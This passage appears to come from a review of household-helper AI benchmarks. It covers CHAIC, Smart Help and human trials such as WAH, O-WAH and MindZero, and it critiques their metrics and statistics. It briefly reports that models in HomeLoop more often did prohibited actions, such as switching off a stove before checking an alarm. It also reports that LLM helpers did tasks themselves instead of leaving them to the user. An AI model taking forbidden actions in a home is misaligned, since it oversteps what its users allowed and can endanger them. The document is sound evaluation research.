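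In the obstacle task, it makes sense for the helper to clear a path first so that the wheelchair user can work too. Du and colleagues report that the helpers based on GPT-4 and GPT-4o often carried objects by themselves instead. This behavior is hard to see in the transport rate but visible in another of their measures, the share of the pair's deliveries that the helper made.

| Helper | Transport rate | Helper's share of deliveries | Estimated targets delivered by the wheelchair user |
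|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | – | 0.07 |
| Rule-based | 0.44 | 19% | 0.36 |
| Vision | 0.40 | 17% | 0.33 |
| Action recognition | 0.42 | 45% | 0.23 |
| Oracle | 0.60 | 38% | 0.37 |

The last column is a rough estimate calculated from the averages in the other two. It suggests that the complaint applies mainly to the action-recognition helper. The rule-based and action-recognition helpers have almost the same transport rate, but the wheelchair user did far more with the rule-based one. Someone who wants to get around their own home would probably care about that difference.

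Efficiency improvement is an even less useful metric in this task. If the partner delivers nothing alone, a helper that brings a single object scores 100%. The action-recognition helper scored 0.89 and the oracle 0.87, although the oracle's team delivered far more.

The language models also judged distances badly, often choosing a far object over a nearer one of the same kind and leaving too little time to walk to the destination. They were slow to respond when the child ran away in the shopping task. The child was away from the partner in 38% of frames with the action-recognition helper, 30% with the rule-based one and 17% with the oracle.

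No one seems to have published CHAIC scores for newer models, but related tests suggest that judging when to act is still difficult. In *HomeLoop* (2026), which combines household robots with networked sensors and alarms, the best model scored 61.9%. Models failed by doing something prohibited more than twice as often as by missing a required action. They often turned off the stove before finding out what had set off the alarm.

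### Measuring whether the helper understood the limits

CHAIC measures how well the helper infers the goal, but not whether it understands what the partner can't do. A helper might fetch the high objects because it saw the child fail to reach them, or because they were nearby, and the score would be the same. Telling these cases apart requires comparing helpers that differ only in what they know about the partner's limits.

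In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with simulated robots. The helper watches two robots carry an object together, one of which has a hidden fault, such as a joint that moves too slowly. The helper then takes the other robot's place and has to help carry the object around obstacles. This resembles the two phases of the original Watch-And-Help, except that the helper uses what it learned about its partner's limits in the first phase, rather than what it learned about the goal.

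A fault can be hard to detect by watching because the other robot may compensate for it. If one arm lifts slowly and the other slows down to match, the object still moves smoothly. Ye and colleagues therefore use inverse planning to infer faults instead of goals, looking for the possible fault that best explains both robots' movements. With two fixed arms, this roughly halved the errors compared with watching only the faulty robot.

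| What the helper knows about the fault | Rod on a flat plane | Two fixed arms | Two mobile arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.9% | 0.0% | 25.9% |
| What it inferred from eight demonstrations | 92.6% | 85.2% | 63.0% |
| The true fault | 96.3% | 88.9% | 70.4% |

The percentages are success rates on the new tasks. Knowing the partner's limits clearly matters, and the helper can infer most of what it needs to know. But the helper was given the goal, saw everything, had a fixed list of possible faults and knew how its partner made decisions.

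People are less predictable. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* that someone who leaves a bulky box for the robot to carry may be unable to lift it or may prefer another job. They collected 225 recordings of 15 people playing *Overcooked* and found that people often behaved differently from a planner with the same abilities. Comparing each person's behavior with a varied set of plausible plans, instead of a single best plan, substantially improved the estimates of what they could do.

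A robot can also look for signs of a limit before anything goes wrong. *PARAssist* (2026) has a home robot use camera images to assess its user on 15 criteria from standard tests of physical and mental capacity, including overhead reach, bending and grip strength.

### Smart Help: a penalty for unnecessary help

CHAIC rewards a helper for doing as much as possible. In Smart Help, an earlier benchmark, the helper should leave people the parts of a task they can manage, to protect their self-esteem and let them practise. Smart Help, by Cao and colleagues, describes each simulated person with six numbers: how high they can reach, how much weight they can lift, and how well they can open things, close them, switch them on and switch them off.

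In one example, a person wanted to cook a potato but couldn't open the microwave. A helper trained without regard for the person's feelings opened it and later also switched it off, while the Smart Help version only opened it.

During training, the helper earns 20 points for completing one of the person's goals, but receives a 30-point penalty if the person could have completed it alone, for a net loss of 10. The helper loses only 0.12 points per step and an episode lasts at most 30 steps, so finishing sooner saves at most 3.6 points and can never make up for unnecessary help. The helper has a reason to complete such a goal only if the task would otherwise remain unfinished, which carries a 20-point penalty.

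Cao and colleagues measure *helping necessity*, the share of the helper's completed goals that the person could not have completed, and *helping rate*, how often the helper steps in when the person needs help.

| Helper | Tasks completed | Helping necessity | Helping rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.4% | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.5% | 38.2% | 38.1% |
| Learned, no penalty | 48.8% | 45.5% | 49.6% |
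| Learned, penalty from the start | 18.1% | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| Learned, penalty added later (Smart Help) | 48.3% | 49.8% | 50.6% |
| Planner given the true goal | 59.3% | 61.0% | 67.8% |

Adding the penalty after the helper had learned the basic skills raised helping necessity by 4.3 percentage points and barely changed the number of completed tasks. Cao and colleagues call this a great improvement, but it could be partly chance, since they used around 420 test episodes and reported no margins of error. Applying the penalty from the start made the helper much worse at everything, probably because it discouraged helping before the helper had learned how.

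The printed formula for helping necessity is also inconsistent with the table. It gives unfinished tasks a score of zero, so the result can't exceed the share of tasks completed, but the reported value is higher than that share in most rows. Cao and colleagues must have calculated it another way, perhaps by including unfinished tasks.

### Whether the score captures practice and self-esteem

The planner given the true goal has the highest helping necessity in the table, although it takes no account of feelings. It can score this high because everyone in the test needs help. Cao and colleagues left out the seven combinations of task and ability in which the person could finish alone, so the test never includes someone who would be better off without a helper, which is when restraint matters most.

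The penalty also models practice poorly. People usually practise things they can't quite do yet, but the helper earns its full 20 points for taking over those things. The simulated person's abilities stay fixed during an episode, so they never improve by trying again.

Parents of adults with intellectual disabilities described this conflict between speed and practice in *What's going to happen after I'm gone?* (2026). They took over tasks when time was short, although they knew it could hold their children back. One parent sets the shower temperature and leaves their son to do the rest, which is close to what Smart Help rewards. *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (2025) warns that frail people who rely too much on a robot may become frailer, and recommends an adjustable level of help.

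Self-esteem also depends on more than ability. A person with arthritis may be able to open a jar and still be glad of help, while another may resent help with something they can't do. The Smart Help reward counts help as unwelcome in the first case and welcome in the second. Cao and colleagues did not ask real people how the help felt.

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) asked care-home residents, relatives and staff about a robot that reminds a resident to attend therapy. All the groups put the resident's decision ahead of care, and most thought the robot should encourage the resident before accepting a refusal. Neither Smart Help nor CHAIC lets the simulated person refuse.

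## Checking the results with real people

Almost all the scores so far come from helpers working with a simulated Alice. In four small studies, people controlled her instead. The helpers mostly ranked in the same order as in simulation, so the simulated tests seem adequate for distinguishing a clearly better helper from a worse one. But the studies are too small to show how much time any of these helpers would save a person.

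| Test | People and trials | Conditions | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAH, 2020 | 12 people, 90 trials, 30 tasks | Planner with an inferred goal, hybrid, planner with a random goal | Same ranking as in simulation; the random-goal helper did less harm |
| O-WAH, 2023 | 10 people, 40 trials, 10 tasks | Alone, NOPA, single-guess helper, random-goal helper | Same ranking; no significant change in NOPA's speedup (p = .40) |
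| C-WAH, 2023 | 8 people, 80 trials, 10 tasks | Alone, planner, CoELA with and without messages | Trust of 6.3 out of 7 with messages and 4.7 without (p = 0.0003) |
| O-WAH in *MindZero*, 2026 | 12 people, 4 tasks | Alone, Qwen3-4B before and after training, Gemini-3-Flash | Speedups of 2.6%, 19.7% and 23.4%; no significant difference between the last two (p = 0.24) |

### Working around a mistaken helper

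In the WAH study, each participant did seven or eight trials and worked with every helper at least twice. After each trial, they rated the helper from 1 to 7 on how much it knew about the goal, how helpful it was and whether they would trust it to do its job. On the helpfulness scale, 1 meant the helper had hurt and 4 meant neutral. Puig and colleagues found that these ratings agreed with the measured performance.

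Only the random-goal helper did significantly better with people than with the simulated Alice (p = .03 for cumulative reward), mainly because more of its episodes ended in success. In the wine-glass episode from earlier, for example, the simulated Alice fought the helper over the glass until time ran out, while the participant put everything else on the table first and then went back for the glass.

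This worked partly because an episode ends as soon as every goal predicate is true. Once the other objects were in place, the glass had to be on the table for only one step. In a real kitchen, the helper might then have taken it away again.

Puig and colleagues gave the helper the same random goals in both conditions, so the improvement came from the participants, not the helper. A trial with people can therefore make a bad helper look better than it is, because people are good at coping with it. Alice, the simulated person, copes poorly, so the simulated test can make the helper look worse than it is. One remedy would be to program Alice to postpone any placement that the helper keeps undoing.

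### Speedups with online helpers

The O-WAH participants had never used the system before and didn't know which helper they were working with. Puig and colleagues spread the 40 trials over ten tasks and four conditions, an average of one trial per combination. The speedup for a task may therefore be based on one person's run alone and a single run with help. If the person working alone was unusually quick, every helper would look worse on that task. The WAH study had a steadier baseline because it averaged two people's runs, although those people did not take part in the trials with helpers.

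The p-value of .40 for NOPA does not rule out a large difference between helping people and helping the planner. The observed gap was 0.87 standard errors (t(9) = 0.87). A 95% confidence interval would extend to about 3.1 standard errors in the same direction, so the true gap could be more than three times the observed one. With ten tasks, this kind of test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is about as large as its standard deviation across tasks.

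*MindZero* is the only one of the four papers to publish the steps for each task.

| Task | Person alone | With the trained Qwen3-4B | With Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| 5 | 47 | 44 | 39 |
| 8 | 47 | 41 | 44 |
| 13 | 114 | 97 | 91 |

Both helpers saved steps on all four tasks. The speedups are close to the simulated ones, which were 2.3% for the untrained model, 19.1% for the trained one and 17.7% for Gemini-3-Flash. This is the best evidence so far that the size of a simulated speedup can carry over to people. But the simulated figures come from 16 tasks and the figures with people from only four, so the close match may be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the trained model's 19.7% speedup, calculated from the four task averages, runs from roughly zero to 40%.

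The top two helpers also swapped places, with the trained model slightly ahead of Gemini-3-Flash in simulation and slightly behind it with people. Zhang, Lu and colleagues describe the two as comparable because the difference was not significant (p = 0.24). That value matches a one-sided test on the four task averages; a two-sided test gives about 0.49. Neither result shows that the helpers are equally good. The 95% interval for Gemini-3-Flash's lead runs from about −11 to +19 percentage points, so either could be much better.

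### People trusted a helper that talked

Switching off messages between two CoELA agents had made no significant difference in C-WAH, but it slowed the pair down when one partner was a person. Zhang and colleagues describe a trial in which the participant told CoELA what he had done and suggested how to split the search. CoELA replied with its own plan, and the two divided the rooms perfectly. Two copies of CoELA often choose sensibly without discussion, but a person can't easily predict what an unfamiliar agent will do next unless it tells them.

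Participants also finished faster with CoELA than with the planner, which could send only fixed sentences about what it had placed, what it planned to do and what it had found. They preferred CoELA, which could reply to their messages.

The gap of 1.6 points in trust is large for a seven-point scale, but the p-value of 0.0003 probably makes it look more certain than it is. Eight people supplied all the ratings, about 20 per condition if the trials were evenly divided, so one trusting person could have raised several of them. The question also covered both how much participants trusted the agent and whether they would feel safe doing the task with it or would rather work alone, and someone could prefer company without trusting the helper's judgement.

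The study also did not test whether people's trust in CoELA was justified. CoELA had the correct goal in every trial, so no participant worked with a helper that communicated fluently but had the wrong goal. People might trust such a helper for longer than a silent one, and be slower to work around it.

In another VirtualHome study, *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024), a simulated result did not hold with real people. Twelve people did 60 trials, some alone and some with one of four assistants. One assistant sent no messages. Another, the "goal-agnostic" one, told its partner about random objects whose locations the partner didn't know. In simulation, this assistant did slightly better than the silent one because its messages were occasionally useful. The advantage disappeared with people, who stopped paying attention after enough irrelevant messages, while a simulated partner keeps reading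 them.

GOMA, which chooses messages that matter for the partner's goal, did best in both settings. It also received the highest ratings, and participants thought only GOMA understood the person's goal, even though CoELA inferred goals by the same method in this study. The difference was in what the two assistants said. In the simulated trials, CoELA reported only on its own part of the work, such as a fork it had been asked to find, while GOMA might tell someone opening the fridge that the plates were on the coffee table.

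Ratings of understanding therefore depend partly on how a helper communicates. The helpers in WAH were silent, so participants could judge them only by their actions. This may be one reason the ratings followed performance so closely.

No one seems to have published a study with more than 12 participants on any of these tests.

### Agreement in ranking and agreement in size

Suppose three helpers have speedups of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 with the simulated Alice, and 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 with people. The rankings are the same, but none of the helpers would be worth having. The ranking is enough for a researcher choosing which helper to develop further, but someone deciding whether to put a robot in their kitchen needs to know the size of the speedup with people.

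With only three helpers, the rankings could also match by chance fairly easily. There are six possible orders, so this would happen one time in six. But in both WAH and O-WAH, one of the three helpers was pursuing a random goal, and almost anyone would have expected it to come last. That leaves only the order of the other two in each study, which would match half the time even if they were equally good with people.

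*Habitat 3.0* (2023) introduces another household simulator and also tests robots with real people. It makes the suitably modest claim that automated evaluation can give an indication of the "relative ordering" of different robots when they work with people.

Puig and colleagues concluded in 2020 that working with the simulated Alice is generally comparable to working with a real person, because the differences were not significant for the planner (p = .1) or the hybrid (p = .62). But rewards tended to be higher with people for all three helpers. Participants in the earlier experiment were also slightly faster than the simulated Alice when working alone, so some of the extra reward may come from people being better at the chores. Cumulative reward can't separate that from better help.

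To show that two speedups are practically equal, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters, then collect enough data for the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall within that limit. None of the four studies did this. If speedups vary between tasks as much as they did for the trained model in *MindZero*, about 28 tasks would be enough to estimate one helper's average speedup to within five percentage points, and the WAH study already had 30.

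### A set goal in someone else's kitchen

The studies made people behave rather like the planner, and adding more participants would not fix that. Puig and colleagues showed the WAH participants the exact goal and told them to finish as fast as possible. This allows a fair comparison with the simulated Alice, who works the same way, but it removes much of what makes people hard to help at home, where they may start cooking before deciding what to make or stop halfway through to answer the door.

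The controls had a similar effect, because participants chose actions from menus and the simulator recorded each choice as a named action on a numbered object. A helper never had to work out which of two glasses someone was reaching for. The trials therefore tested the helpers on human decisions but not on human movements, which a robot would have to interpret before it could infer a person's goal.

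The *MindZero* interface gave participants further help by showing their progress towards the goal, a map of the home, and what the helper was currently doing. In a real kitchen, a person would have to look up from their work to notice that the robot was taking the wrong plate.

All the speedups are measured in steps, so they also leave out the time people spent reading menus or waiting for the helper. In the trials for PARTNR, the larger household benchmark, Chang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's faster responses were important when it worked with people. The person and robot needed fewer steps, and the robot took over more of the person's work.

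Participants had no stake in the apartment, since they didn't own the plates or have to close the cupboards afterwards. A *MindZero* session also lasted only about an hour, and someone who found a helper amusing for that long might find it exhausting after a week. All 12 *MindZero* participants were students at one university, so the study gives little evidence of how the helpers would suit an older person who has kept the same kitchen for decades. Neither O-WAH study reports how participants felt about the help, so there are no published trust ratings for NOPA or MindZero.

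None of these studies compared the artificial helpers with a human one. Chang and colleagues did this for PARTNR, where people worked alone, with another person, or with a robot guided by a language model. Two people outperformed one, which suggests that the tasks leave room for a good partner to help. The same comparison would be especially useful in O-WAH, where a person could watch and help Alice without being told her goal. This would show how much of the oracle's speedup is realistic for a helper that has to infer the goal.
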